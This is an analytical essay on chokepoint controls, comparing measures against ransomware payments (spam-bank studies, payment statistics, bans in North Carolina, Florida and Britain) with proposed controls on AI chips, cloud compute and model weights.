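# Chokepoint controls on ransomware payments and on AI compute: what worked, and what carries over

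## What a chokepoint is, and where ransomware and AI development have them

In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a victim's data, steal it, or both, and demand payment, usually in cryptocurrency. The criminals often live where the victim's police cannot reach them, so governments have targeted what the crime depends on: the ransom payment, the businesses that turn it into spendable money, and the servers the gangs use. Similar reasoning now shapes policy on advanced artificial intelligence. Governments restrict sales of the most powerful chips, and some proposals would have cloud companies check who rents large amounts of processing power and developers guard the files that make up a trained model.

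A chokepoint is a step that an activity must pass through and that few parties control, so the activity can be monitored or blocked there. Controls on ransomware payments and on AI compute both target such steps. Ransomware has the longer record, with years of payments, sanctions and seizures. How much we can learn from that record about AI depends on whether AI development has chokepoints of the same kind.

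### Four tests

A step in an activity works as a chokepoint to the degree that it passes four tests. First, the step is necessary, meaning that people who want to carry on the activity cannot skip or replace it on terms they would accept. Second, few parties control it. Third, those parties can see what passes through it well enough to tell the harmful traffic from the rest. Fourth, a government can make them act, by law, by licence or by pressuring someone who has a contract with them.

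Many steps pass some of these tests but are still useless for control. A ransomware gang needs electricity, few companies supply it in any one place, and governments regularly give those companies orders, but a power company cannot tell a gang's electricity use from the neighbours'. An exchange (a business that swaps cryptocurrency for other cryptocurrency or ordinary money) may know that it handles ransoms but operate in a country where nobody will make it stop.

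Governments also use chokepoints in different ways. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) examined how states use the networks of the world economy against each other. Newcomers to these networks tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, so most traffic eventually runs through a few hubs that individual users find very hard to avoid. A state with power over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's plan for a building in which a central observer can see everyone. It can also block others from the hub or punish them for using it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

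A state may be able to get information from a network's hub without being able to make the hub cut others off. For either, it needs jurisdiction over the hub and suitable laws and agencies at home. In financial messaging, the system through which banks arrange international transfers, the United States and its allies could oblige the hub to do both. On the internet, the United States could get information from the hub companies, but it had no domestic institutions for demanding that they cut other states out of the network.

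Blocking activity at a chokepoint, unlike watching it unnoticed, leads the people affected to look for another way. When Britain dominated the world's submarine telegraph cables, Germany tried to develop wireless. This is generally called displacement, which means that an activity moves to another target, place, method or name after a control comes in.

### The spam studies

The founding case of chokepoint analysis in cybercrime research is junk email. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed what happens after someone clicks on a spam advertisement for pills, replica watches or pirated software. The seller needs a domain name from a registrar, a web server, a bank to take the card payment and a supplier to post the goods. The researchers looked for the step where sellers had the fewest alternatives.

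From August to October 2010, researchers collected nearly 1 billion web addresses from spam, visited sites on the domains that accounted for 98% of them, and sorted the shops they found into 45 sales programmes. A programme runs the shops and pays independent spammers a commission, an arrangement that ransomware gangs also use. The researchers then attempted 120 purchases with prepaid Visa cards, of which 76 reached authorisation, and used the card records to identify the sellers' banks. They found 13 banks. Three of these, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled the payments for over 95% of the goods, weighted by spam volume.

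Whether a step is a chokepoint depends on how many others could take it over, and how quickly, as well as on how few parties hold it today. A single Russian registrar accounted for almost 40% of the advertised domains, but sellers could choose from roughly 900 accredited registrars, buy domains in bulk for under a dollar each, and rent a new server for as little as $30 a month. A new merchant account was harder to get, because it took days or weeks of checks and payment companies held back part of the seller's revenue as security. When Levchenko and colleagues kept buying for another four months, many programmes had changed banks, but only one bank turned up that had not been in the original set.

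The 95% figure is based on the assumption that each programme used the same bank for all its sites, and the test purchases bore this out with two small exceptions. It also covers only three kinds of goods. In *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011), Virus Bulletin welcomed the research but warned against assuming that closing the three banks would end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before and much spam does not directly sell anything.

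Within a year, researchers could study a real attempt to cut off sellers' card payments. Visa tightened its rules for high-risk online sellers in June 2011. Owners of the copied brands began making undercover purchases and complaining to the card networks about the merchant accounts that received the payments. The networks could then fine the bank or, as a last resort, stop it from issuing merchant accounts. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tracked the results in *Priceless*. Over two years they attempted 676 purchases from 25 pharmacy programmes and 15 software programmes and completed 429 of them, through 30 banks. They also obtained the dates of roughly 170 complaints. When a merchant account fell out of use, they checked where the same programme's next payment went.

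| Next purchase from the programme | Pharmacies, no complaint | Pharmacies, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went to the same bank | 49 of 141 (35%) | 3 of 32 (9%) | 18 of 44 (41%) | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| Went to a different bank | 66 (47%) | 25 (78%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (50%) |
| No further purchase succeeded | 26 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 8 (18%) | 6 (38%) |

After complaints, sellers lost their bank and often the money it was holding back, which in many cases could exceed $1 million. Whether they also lost the business depended on what they sold. The share of accounts that were never replaced doubled among software sellers but did not rise among pharmacies, where a small fall comes from only four cases and is not meaningful. McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to persistence. One software manufacturer had targeted every programme and then each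 new account the programmes opened, until a member of a Russian-language forum wrote that "all OEM affiliate programs have closed" (OEM is the trade's name for pirated software). The campaign against pharmacies was less consistent, and its targets were bigger and richer.

These numbers are small, and the complaints were not randomly assigned. A purchase could also fail either because the seller had lost its bank or because it had recognised an undercover buyer. But the sellers' countermeasures suggest the same conclusion as the table. Pharmacies began telephoning new customers, asking for scans of identity documents, and disguising their sales from the banks. In 2010 close to 90% of pharmacy payments carried the correct category code, but by the last two months of the study nearly 70% carried a false one. Two programmes selling pirated software kept their accounts by dropping the complaining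 manufacturer's products while continuing to pirate other manufacturers'. These measures also lost them sales. After one pharmacy programme demanded photo identification, one of its advertisers reported that only about a tenth of his orders were going through. Sellers did eventually find outside help. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy, 2016) described companies that offered shops selling counterfeits card processing built to withstand complaints.

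The pressure on the banks came mainly from private companies. The United States had no authority over a bank in Baku, but Visa did, by contract, and the brand owners did the investigating. According to Krebs on Security (2012), the research suggested that such companies might be far more effective against this kind of crime than stricter laws. The government played a modest part, with a White House office helping to negotiate the agreements under which the card networks acted on complaints.

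Who was paying also matters. Some sellers who lost their card processing tried Western Union, PayPal and even Bitcoin, but by all accounts this failed for the software sellers. People shopping for cheap pills or software go elsewhere when the checkout is awkward, whereas a company with locked files has no other seller to turn to and will learn to buy Bitcoin if it has to.

### One ransomware attack, from access to cash-out

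Ransomware attacks can begin with a gang buying access to a company's network. Aleksei Volkov, a Russian, broke into company networks and sold access to a gang called Yanluowang. He charged US$1,000 in bitcoin up front and a cut of any ransom, according to Cyber Daily's *Russian initial access broker pleads guilty to hacking charges in US court* (2025). Police can arrest such a broker if he travels. They arrested Volkov in Rome, and a US court later sentenced him to 81 months in prison, as CyberScoop's *Russian access broker sentenced to over 6 years in prison* reported. But the sale of access looks like a poor chokepoint, because access that sells for $1,000 is hardly scarce.

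Much of the ransomware trade now gets its tools through ransomware-as-a-service, in which operators supply the malware and infrastructure, and affiliates carry out attacks for a share of each ransom. *Showing the Receipts* (Cable, Gray and McCoy, 2024) notes that affiliates may move freely from one group to another, so disrupting one operator can leave its affiliates able to keep working. But operators need servers to host the site where victims negotiate and the leak site, a web page on which the group names victims and publishes stolen data. These are the targets of takedowns, in which authorities or companies seize or disable criminal servers, sites or accounts.

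The affiliate copies the data, locks it and leaves a ransom note. Volkov's accomplices demanded tens of millions of dollars and received millions, according to the US Department of Justice. When victims refused to pay, the gang put their confidential files on its leak site, according to ITPro's *Russian sentenced to jail for his part in ransomware attacks*. The victim's decision whether to pay is a possible control point. A ban on ransom payments would target that decision, and the payment rate, the share of ransomware victims who pay, would show whether the ban worked.

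A victim who considers paying usually hires a negotiator. If the negotiator reaches a deal with the criminals, money leaves the victim's bank account, and an exchange or a private trading desk turns it into cryptocurrency. *Mapping the Ransomware Payment Ecosystem* (Brammer, 2022) charts what each business involved may be able to see. An insurer generally knows the size of the demand, though most victims have no insurance. An incident-response firm that negotiates may hold the criminals' messages. A bank can recognise a ransom payment only if its customer mentions it.

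The paying side of the chain may be more concentrated than it looks. Cable and colleagues traced 465 addresses, which received $401 million between 2019 and 2022, to a single source of funds. They think it belonged to one negotiator working through a trading desk. The same source also accounted for more of the payments than any other in an independent, crowdsourced collection. The identification is an inference from patterns on the blockchain, Bitcoin's public ledger. If it is right, a large part of the ransom money passed through one business working for the victims.

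The negotiator then sends the coins to a wallet that the criminals control. A government can intervene at this step through designation, which means placing a named person, company or wallet on a sanctions list so that dealing with it is unlawful. The operator and the affiliate divide the money, and the affiliate normally takes the larger part. LockBit, one of the best-known groups, advertised a split of 20% for itself and 80% for the affiliate, and payments recorded on the blockchain were split in that proportion.

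Because anyone can follow the coins on the ledger, criminals try to break the trail. They may use a mixer, a service that blends many users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from, and then pass the money through several exchanges. The last step is cash-out, which turns the ransom into money or goods the criminals can use. Exchanges can watch for and block cash-outs if they carry out their know-your-customer (KYC) duty, which is to verify who their customers are and look for signs of misuse. Some exchanges ignore this duty, and criminals can also spend coins on underground markets or buy gold or property.

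Brammer adds a stage after cash-out that she calls resourcing, when the gang pays its people and buys malware and infrastructure for the next attack. *Hit ‘Em Where it Hurts* (Smith, 2025) proposes targeting that stage in particular. According to The Record, Lindy Cameron similarly argued, when she led the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that attacks rely on a complex supply chain and that focusing on particular ransomware strains can mislead.

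### One AI model, from chip to use

Building an AI model requires data, algorithms and compute, which is the processing power used to train or run the model. Engineers count total compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is the easiest of the three to govern. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, but chips are physical objects that a government can keep from a buyer. Large installations of chips also draw enough power to be noticeable, and their output is easy to measure.

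The chain is narrowest at its start, with the chips. A few companies dominate the design of AI chips, their fabrication, and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Export rules can block sales. It is also possible to track the chips, and Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry for this.

The chips go into data centres, and the most advanced models use tens of thousands of them together. Many developers rent this processing power from a compute provider, usually a cloud company. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles for providers: securing models against theft, keeping records of who used how much, verifying what customers tell regulators, and cutting off those who break the rules. A provider can probably use billing and basic technical data to tell a large training run from ordinary use and estimate its size.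 It cannot tell what data the customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a given safety test, without looking into the customer's code and data. Several leading AI firms also run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with providers, so a provider may be checking on itself or its closest partner.

The developer then chooses a design and trains the model by running the data through it and adjusting billions of numbers until the model performs well. Training uses more compute than any other part of development, which is why lawmakers have set compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which legal duties apply. Afterwards the developer improves the model, for instance by fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on selected examples.

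Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Everything needed up to this point is large, expensive and hard to hide, but the weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. The developer can keep the weights secure, a thief can steal them, or the developer can publish them for anyone to download, which makes the model an open-weight model. After publication, nobody can control who gets the weights, so this step is no longer a chokepoint.

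If a developer keeps a model's weights private, people use the model through accounts on the developer's servers, so it can read requests, refuse some and close accounts. Customers can also train another model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. With enough access, a customer can reproduce some of the stronger model's capabilities this way.

Ransomware passes through its chokepoints more often than AI development does. Each ransom has to be paid and cashed out separately, so a control that misses one payment can still catch the next. A model needs its large training run only once. It can then be copied with almost no resources, though running it for many users still takes chips.

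### What "dangerous AI" refers to

AI policy has at least three kinds of adversary, compared with one for ransomware policy. A chokepoint that works against one kind may do nothing against another.

One case is the criminal who misuses a model somebody else built, for example to write malware or run frauds. This person needs only an account or a downloaded copy of the model, not a chip factory or a training run. The relevant places for control are therefore the model's weights and user accounts. Limits on chip sales do little to prevent this misuse, and Sastry and colleagues concede that small-scale uses of compute, including narrow models with dangerous abilities, probably need other tools.

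A hostile state that wants to build its own advanced models needs chips in bulk, so others can hurt it by restricting its chip supply. It also has reason to steal model weights, so guarding them matters too. Customer checks are less effective, because a state can build data centres at home and write the rules for them. It can also fund its own chip industry, which is displacement on a scale no criminal could manage.

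Another target is the legitimate developer who takes undue risks by training or releasing a system without adequate precautions. Such a company has an address, lawyers and a business to lose, so a government can give it orders. But the government lacks a way to know whether the company complied. Heim and colleagues point out that oversight often relies on developers' own reports, which may be unreliable, and they suggest checking those reports against the provider's records. For this target, a chokepoint is mostly useful for monitoring. Blocking applies only after a developer has broken a rule, so the rule has to be written first.

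## Has ransomware declined? What the figures measure

Whether ransomware has declined depends on the measure: the number of attacks, the share of victims who pay, the total that criminals receive, or the harm to victims. Criminals received less in 2024 and 2025 than at their peak in 2023, and most sources agree that victims have become less likely to pay. Governments and security companies often cite falling payments as a sign that controls on ransomware are working. Meanwhile, gangs have claimed far more victims, and a single attack in 2025 did an estimated £1.9 billion of damage.

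The total paid in ransoms equals the number of attacks times the payment rate times the average payment. If attacks double, the payment rate halves and the average payment stays the same, criminals earn the same amount even though twice as many organisations are hit. The total also doesn't measure harm, because a victim who refuses to pay can lose far more than the ransom.

### The total paid

The most quoted totals come from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. It works out which wallets belong to ransomware groups and adds up the payments those wallets receive. Its annual total peaked at $1.25 billion in 2023, according to TechInformed. *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (Chainalysis, 2026) put the total at $892 million for 2024 and $820 million for 2025, a fall of 8%.

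The 8% fall from 2024 to 2025 may not be real. Chainalysis identifies some wallets and payments late, so its figures for recent years tend to grow. It first estimated the 2024 total at $813 million and raised it by almost a tenth over the following year. It expects the 2025 total, first estimated at $820 million, to grow to nearly $900 million or more. A total of $900 million would be about 1% above the revised figure for 2024. The first estimate for 2025 was also about 1% above the first estimate for 2024, so payments were probably flat between the two years. The drop from 2023 to 2024 is more certain. It was 35% on the first estimate for 2024 and 29% on the revised one, or somewhat more if the 2023 figure has also grown.

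A single payment can noticeably change these totals. In 2024 a Fortune 50 company paid the largest known ransom, $75 million, to a group called Dark Angels, according to *Worldwide Ransomware, 2024* (2025), a report by the US intelligence centre CTIIC. That is more than the $72 million difference between Chainalysis's totals for 2024 and 2025.

American banks and other financial firms must report suspicious transactions to the US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, which searches those reports for ransomware. FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) puts ransomware payments at $1.1 billion in 2023 and $734 million in 2024, a fall of a third. The number of incidents hardly changed, from 1,512 to 1,476, so the average amount per incident fell from about $730,000 to about $500,000. The median payment fell by only 11%, to $155,257, which suggests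 that much of the drop came from the largest payments.

FinCEN's figures include attempted as well as completed payments, and omit any that banks did not recognise as ransom payments. FinCEN stopped collecting data on 1 February 2025, probably too early to capture every attack from late 2024. Its figures are also slightly inconsistent. A 77% rise to $1.1 billion in 2023 implies about $620 million for 2022, which brings the three years to roughly $2.5 billion, but FinCEN gives a three-year total of "more than $2.1 billion". Still, FinCEN and Chainalysis used different methods and both found a drop of around 30% in 2024, so the drop is probably real. It may not last, since FinCEN also recorded a dip in 2022, before the record year of 2023.

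### The number of attacks

Nobody has a full count of ransomware attacks. Most published counts tally the victims named on gangs' leak sites. The tracking service eCrime.ch found 50% more claimed victims in 2025 than in 2024. GuidePoint, a security company, counted 7,515 victims in 2025, up 58%, according to TechNadu's *Ransomware Attacks Surged 58% in 2025, New Report Finds*. Tech Newsday's *Ransomware attacks jumped more than 50% in 2025, report finds* (2026) reported that another security company, Emsisoft, counted more than 8,000. Emsisoft's increase of over 50% is measured from 2023, so it implies slower growth than the other two counts. The rise continued into 2026, with activity reaching new highs in the third quarter, according to Connolly's *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2026* (2026), a report for Emsisoft.

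Gangs usually name a victim on their leak sites to put pressure on it, so organisations that pay quickly often never appear. The number of names can therefore rise simply because fewer victims pay. If 60 of 100 victims pay and the gangs name the other 40, a fall to 30 payers raises the number of names to 70, with no additional attacks. The real effect is probably smaller. Among clients of Coveware, a company that negotiates with gangs for victims, the payment rate fell from about 30% in 2024 to 24% in 2025. At those rates, the share of victims who refuse rises from 70% to 76%, which would increase the number of names by only about 9%.

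Arete, an incident-response company, told Chainalysis that several gangs had also inflated the counts in 2025 by reposting old victims or copying names from other groups' sites.

Other sources give quite different counts. In 2024 CTIIC recorded a 15% rise in reported attacks worldwide, while FinCEN recorded a 2% fall in American incidents. Apostol reports in *Kaspersky 2026 Ransomware Report Details Shifting Threats* that the antivirus company Kaspersky found the share of organisations affected by ransomware fell in every region in 2025. One possible reason is that an antivirus company mostly detects malware, and many gangs now steal data without locking anything.

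Even the number of gangs is uncertain. GuidePoint counted 124 in 2025, while Chainalysis cited analyses that tracked as many as 85. The security company Black Kite had counted 146 by June 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware in 2026* (2026). But Check Point Research (2026) found that the number posting victims fell from 85 to 71 in the first quarter of 2026. Most of the newcomers in Check Point's count had posted fewer than ten victims, so the totals depend heavily on how researchers treat very small groups.

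Even with these reservations, the figures allow a rough estimate of what criminals earn per attack. In 2025 their revenue was 0.92 times that of the year before, while claimed attacks were 1.5 times as many, so revenue per claimed attack fell by about 39%. If the 2025 total grows to $900 million, the annual decline in revenue disappears, but revenue per claimed attack is still down by about a third. If attacks also really rose by only 20%, with the rest of the increase coming from reposts and refusals, the fall would be about 16%. Corsin Camichel, who founded eCrime.ch, thinks that attackers are "working harder for diminishing returns". That seems right unless the true number of attacks barely grew.

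### The payment rate

Estimates of the payment rate differ widely because each source covers a different group of victims. Chainalysis's figures, as given in Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, cover the ransomware economy as a whole. Coveware's figures cover its own clients, and its parent company, Veeam, published them in *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) and an earlier edition. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 2,158 organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees, all hit by ransomware in the previous 12 months.

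| Payment rate | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, from Chainalysis | 79% | 72% | 64% | 29% | – |
| Veeam, Coveware's clients | 41% | 37% | 30% | 24% | 23% (Q1), 19% (Q2) |
| Sophos, victims with encrypted data, by year of survey | 46% | 46% | 56% | 49% | 48% |
| Sophos, recalculated for all attacks | – | 35% | 39% | 25% | 27% |

Chainalysis's figures are believable evidence that the payment rate fell, but not that it fell as far as they show. The rate fell slowly for two years and then more than halved in one, to 28% in 2025. No other source shows a break like that. Chainalysis connects the low rate to the surge in claimed attacks, so it probably divides payments by a number that includes claimed victims. If so, a 50% rise in claims could lower the rate from 63% to 42% with no change in the number of payments. Chainalysis's 2024 rate is also in doubt,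 because a year earlier TechRadar's *Less than half of ransomware incidents end in payment* had reported a rate below 50% from Chainalysis's own research.

Coveware's series is steadier and goes back further. Its average annual payment rate fell from 77% to 24% over seven years, and the biggest drop, from 70% to 49%, came between 2020 and 2021. Veeam warns that the data come from casework and are not a representative sample. Companies that hire a professional negotiator may well differ from those that panic and pay on their own. In the third quarter of 2026 the rate rose slightly from its record low, but nearly 80% of incidents still ended without payment, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026).

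Sophos's headline payment rate, by contrast, rose from 26% in 2020 to 48% in 2026. But Sophos counts payments only among organisations whose data was encrypted. This excludes organisations that stopped an attack early and leaves those in deeper trouble. In the 2026 survey, 56% of attacks ended in encryption and 48% of those victims paid, so about 27% of all attacks led to a payment. The same calculation for 2024 gives 39%. On this basis, Sophos's and Coveware's figures are much closer than their headline rates are, although the recalculated Sophos rate rose slightly in the latest survey because more attacks reached encryption.

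Some surveys give higher figures. SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026) reports that the security company Proofpoint found that 54% of victims worldwide pay, and 58% in Britain. A British minister could therefore cite a payment rate of 58% or around 20%, depending on the source.

The payment rate also depends on the kind of attack. A company with good backups can recover locked files, but it cannot recall stolen ones or check that a gang has deleted them. In the second quarter of 2026, just 15% of Coveware's clients who had suffered only data theft paid. In the same quarter, the share of its cases that reached encryption or other disruption fell from 58% to 42%. As gangs move towards theft alone, the overall payment rate will tend to fall even if victims of each kind of attack pay as often as before. Sophos's survey can hardly measure this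 effect, because only 2% of its respondents reported extortion without encryption.

### The size of payments

Chainalysis's median payment rose 368%, from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,556 in 2025. Over roughly the same period, Sophos's median fell from $1 million to $769,000. FinCEN's median for 2024 was 12 times Chainalysis's for the same year. The sources evidently cover different victims. Sophos, for example, leaves out organisations with fewer than 100 employees, and small victims tend to pay small ransoms.

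People disagree about why Chainalysis's median payment rose. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reported that more gangs were focusing on larger victims, but Camichel sees a shift towards small and medium-sized ones. The median could also have risen without any victim paying more. Suppose five victims pay $5,000, $8,000, $13,000, $60,000 and $900,000, for a median of $13,000. If the two who paid least refuse the next year and the others pay the same, the median rises to $60,000, while the total falls by about 1%.

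Average payments are also unstable. In the second quarter of 2026, Coveware's mean payment rose 176% to $1.88 million while its median halved to $150,000. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) attributes this to a handful of very large payments, including some from law firms that wanted to keep stolen client files secret. In the next quarter, the mean fell 45% to $1.03 million and the median rose 167% to $400,000. Because the mean and median moved in opposite directions, each quarter's figures could be used to argue either that ransoms were rising or that they were falling.

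### The harm to victims

Ransoms are a small part of what ransomware costs. An attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production lines in several countries and caused £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) in damage, three times the ransoms that Chainalysis traced worldwide that year. Payment totals also don't measure harms such as the exposure of almost 2.7 million patients' records in an attack on DaVita, an American dialysis company.

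Ransom payments can fall while the total cost of attacks rises. In 2023 ransomware hit two large casino companies within days of each other. One reportedly paid $15 million, while the other refused and lost an estimated $100 million over 10 days of downtime, according to Veeam. Refusing may still be better for everyone else, since it leaves the gangs with less money and less reason to attack, but that benefit, if it comes, comes after the victim has borne the cost.

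In its 2026 survey, Sophos found a mean recovery cost of $1.70 million, excluding any ransom. That was 11% higher than in 2025 but well below the $2.73 million of 2024, and the median has stayed at $375,000. So recovering from a typical attack may not have become more expensive, but if there are now many more attacks, the total harm has probably grown.

### Why the totals cannot show which policy worked

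Sources explain the fall in payments differently. CTIIC said that law enforcement had slowed the growth in attacks in 2024. FinCEN noted that payments fell after police action against two leading groups, ALPHV in December 2023 and LockBit in February 2024. The Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026) called the drop only "potentially" due to those operations. Coveware (2025) suggested that companies had better defences and backups. Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows* reported that Coveware later congratulated security staff, police and lawyers alike when the payment rate reached 23%.

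The timing of the decline doesn't establish that the takedowns caused it. Payments in the first half of 2024 were 2.38% higher than a year earlier and then fell by about 35% in the second half, according to TechRepublic's *Ransomware Payments Decreased by 35% in 2024*. This looks like a delayed effect of the takedowns, but a $75 million payment to Dark Angels early in the year more than accounts for the first-half increase, since 2.38% of even the full 2023 total is only about $30 million. Without that payment, the first half would have been down as well. Payments to LockBit can also collapse while its affiliates earn the same money elsewhere, and Coveware's payment rate had been falling for years before either operation.

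Victims' defences also changed over the same period. In Sophos's surveys, the share of attacks that ended in encryption fell from 76% in 2023 to 50% in 2025, which would reduce payments whatever governments did. Stopping attacks before encryption fits the fall in payments better than the use of backups does. The share of encrypted victims who used backups to recover fell from 73% in 2022 to 54% in 2025, before rising to 66% in 2026. The 2025 survey mostly covers attacks from 2024, the year total payments dropped, so victims were relying on backups less when criminals' income fell. Insurers may have contributed by making cover conditional on stronger security, but none of these totals can separate their influence from that of the police.

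Access to victims' networks has also become cheaper for criminals. The average price fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to figures that the security company Darkweb IQ gave to Chainalysis. Darkweb IQ attributes this to automation and a glut of stolen passwords, but says high-level access to large companies still sells at a premium. The number of private offers it tracked rose from 646 in January 2025 to 1,127 in June, then fell to 675 in January 2026.

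Cheaper access makes less promising victims worth attacking. If access costs $1,427 per victim, a criminal hoping for Chainalysis's median ransom of $59,556 needs about one victim in 42 to pay to cover that cost. At $439, one in 136 is enough. In practice a larger share must pay, because criminals have other costs and affiliates must share the ransom, but cheaper access still lets gangs attack more organisations that are unlikely to pay. This raises the number of attacks and lowers the payment rate, even if victims are no more determined to refuse. A government that had just introduced a new control might easily mistake the lower rate for evidence that the control had worked.

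To isolate a policy's effect, researchers need to compare cases where it was applied with similar cases where it wasn't, as McCoy and colleagues did with merchant accounts that had and had not drawn complaints. Annual totals contain no such comparison group. Mandatory reporting of attacks and payments would improve the data, but researchers would still need a comparison group.

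## Banning ransom payments

Paying may be a ransomware victim's best option, but the ransom helps fund later attacks on others. If no victim paid, gangs would have little reason to attack, but no single victim can bring that about by refusing. A ban on payments tries to solve this collective-action problem by making every victim refuse.

The *Ransomware consultation options assessment* (2025) from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, argues that gangs earn money only because victims are willing to pay, and that gangs would lose interest in a country known for not paying.

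It's less clear how much a victim gains by paying. The Home Office cites industry research from 2023 in which organisations that paid had average costs of $5.06 million, excluding the ransom, against $5.17 million for those that refused. A year earlier the gap had been $0.63 million. These averages may hide a real benefit, because victims who pay have often been hit harder to begin with. But if paying gained victims nothing, there would be no collective-action problem, and advising them not to pay might work as well as banning payments.

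A ban reduces attacks only if victims obey it and attackers know about it. Unless it covers nearly everyone, attackers must also be able to tell which organisations are banned from paying. An attack must also cost them more than they can still expect to earn from it. If victims obey but the other conditions fail, criminals earn somewhat less and carry on, while victims lose one way of recovering.

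### An illustration of the economics

Suppose that 28% of victims pay and that the mean payment is $500,000. Both numbers are close to published estimates, but the rest of the example is made up. The average attack brings in 28% of $500,000, or $140,000. A government then bans payments by a group that makes up 20% of victims, and 90% of the would-be payers in that group comply. The ban removes 18% of all payments, so the average attack now brings in $114,800.

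An attack that costs the gang $20,000 is still very profitable when the expected revenue is $140,000. Because the cost is one seventh of that revenue, a ban would have to remove about 86% of payments before attacking at random stopped being worthwhile. If 90% of covered victims complied, the ban would have to cover about 95% of all victims. If fewer than 86% complied, even a ban covering everyone would not be enough.

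The result changes if attackers can tell in advance which organisations the ban covers. An attack on one of them brings in $14,000 on average, $6,000 less than it costs, so a gang that cares about money will leave them alone. A ban on a small group can therefore protect that group if at least 86% of the members that would otherwise pay obey the ban.

The effect on everyone else depends on what limits the gangs. If they are short of staff and time, they will attack other organisations instead. The same number of attacks then falls on the remaining 80% of potential victims, whose risk rises by a quarter. If gangs are short of networks they can break into, they have no other targets to move to, and the total number of attacks falls by 20%.

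In practice, a gang may not learn who its victim is until it has broken in. Suppose it has already spent $12,000 of the $20,000 by then. Finishing the attack costs another $8,000 and brings in $14,000 on average, so the gang will go ahead, even though it would not have chosen this victim at the start. It would abandon the attack at this stage only if compliance were above 94%.

### North Carolina and Florida

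North Carolina was the first American state to ban ransom payments by public bodies. It passed the law in November 2021, according to GovTech's *Experts Remain Divided on N.C. Ransomware Payment Ban*, and Florida followed in 2022. The Record's *An inside look into states' efforts to ban gov't ransomware payments* describes both laws. North Carolina's covers state agencies, cities, counties, schools, community colleges and the state university. It has no exceptions and also forbids these bodies to communicate with the attackers. They must report attacks to the state's technology department, and a task force that includes the National Guard can help them recover. Florida's law bars state agencies, counties and municipalities from paying or otherwise complying with a demand, and requires them to report attacks within 12 hours.

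In the first half of 2022, ransomware hit ten public bodies in North Carolina: two cities, two counties, two school districts, three colleges and a state agency. None paid, according to GovTech. This suggests that compliance with the ban was high, though a body that broke the law would have had good reason to hide a payment.

The evidence on deterrence is much weaker. Attacks on public bodies in the state peaked at 17 in 2020, fell in 2021 and rose again in 2022, after the ban. The state's count for 2022 was ten, below the 2020 peak, but it covered only six months, so the pace was faster than in 2020. The state's chief information officer, Jim Weaver, said it was too early to tell whether the ban deterred anyone. With numbers this small, a real fall of a fifth would mean only three or four fewer attacks a year, which could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

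Public bodies may also have rarely paid before the ban. Allan Liska, a ransomware analyst at the security company Recorded Future, had collected data showing that state entities were already among the victims least likely to pay. In the illustration above, if covered victims had been paying only 10% of the time while the overall rate was still 28%, the same ban would have reduced the income from an average attack by $9,000 instead of $25,200.

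*Roadmap to Potential Prohibition of Ransomware Payments* (Daniel, Davis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the leaders of the Ransomware Task Force, an expert group, saw no clear decrease in attacks from limited bans of this kind. Neither this short memo nor North Carolina's own figures compare the bodies covered by a ban with similar ones in states without a ban, so neither source can show whether a ban had no effect or kept attacks from rising.

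Skertic (2021), in *Cybersecurity Legislation and Ransomware Attacks in the United States, 2015-2019*, compared states, but for the years before either ban. Attacks on state and local bodies were less common where laws held institutions accountable for their own security failures, typically by requiring them to disclose data breaches, but not where laws covered security training. This is a correlation, so other differences between the states may explain it. But it suggests that a payment ban could also help by giving towns more reason to invest in backups, since they couldn't pay a ransom to recover their data. That would make them safer even if criminals didn't know about the ban.

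### The British plan

British government departments already had a policy of not using public money to pay ransoms. In January 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on three further measures. The first would ban payments by all public bodies and by regulated operators of critical national infrastructure, which covers 13 sectors including energy, water, transport and finance. The second, a "payment prevention regime", would require other victims to tell the government before paying and would let officials block the payment. The third would require victims to report attacks.

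The Home Office's *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (2025) reports 273 responses to the proposals. Of those who answered the survey, 72% supported the ban and 60% thought it would deter attacks on the organisations it covered. The most popular version of the prevention regime, which covered the whole economy, had 47% support, and only 27% thought it would be effective in reducing payments. These percentages measure opinion among people who cared enough to respond, and they aren't evidence that a ban would work.

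The government also lacked good numbers. The Home Office estimated that the ban would cover about 12,485 public bodies and 26,668 infrastructure companies. The second number is a guess, set at 1% of all private organisations because there was no strict definition of an infrastructure company. The ministry put the ban's net cost at £2.1 million over ten years but gave no money value to the benefits, so that figure can't show whether the ban is worthwhile. It also warned that it might be unable to measure any fall in payments because it lacked a reliable starting figure. As late as April 2026, a minister told Parliament that no single authoritative estimate of ransom payments existed (Parallel Parliament, *Cybercrime and Cybersecurity*, 2026).

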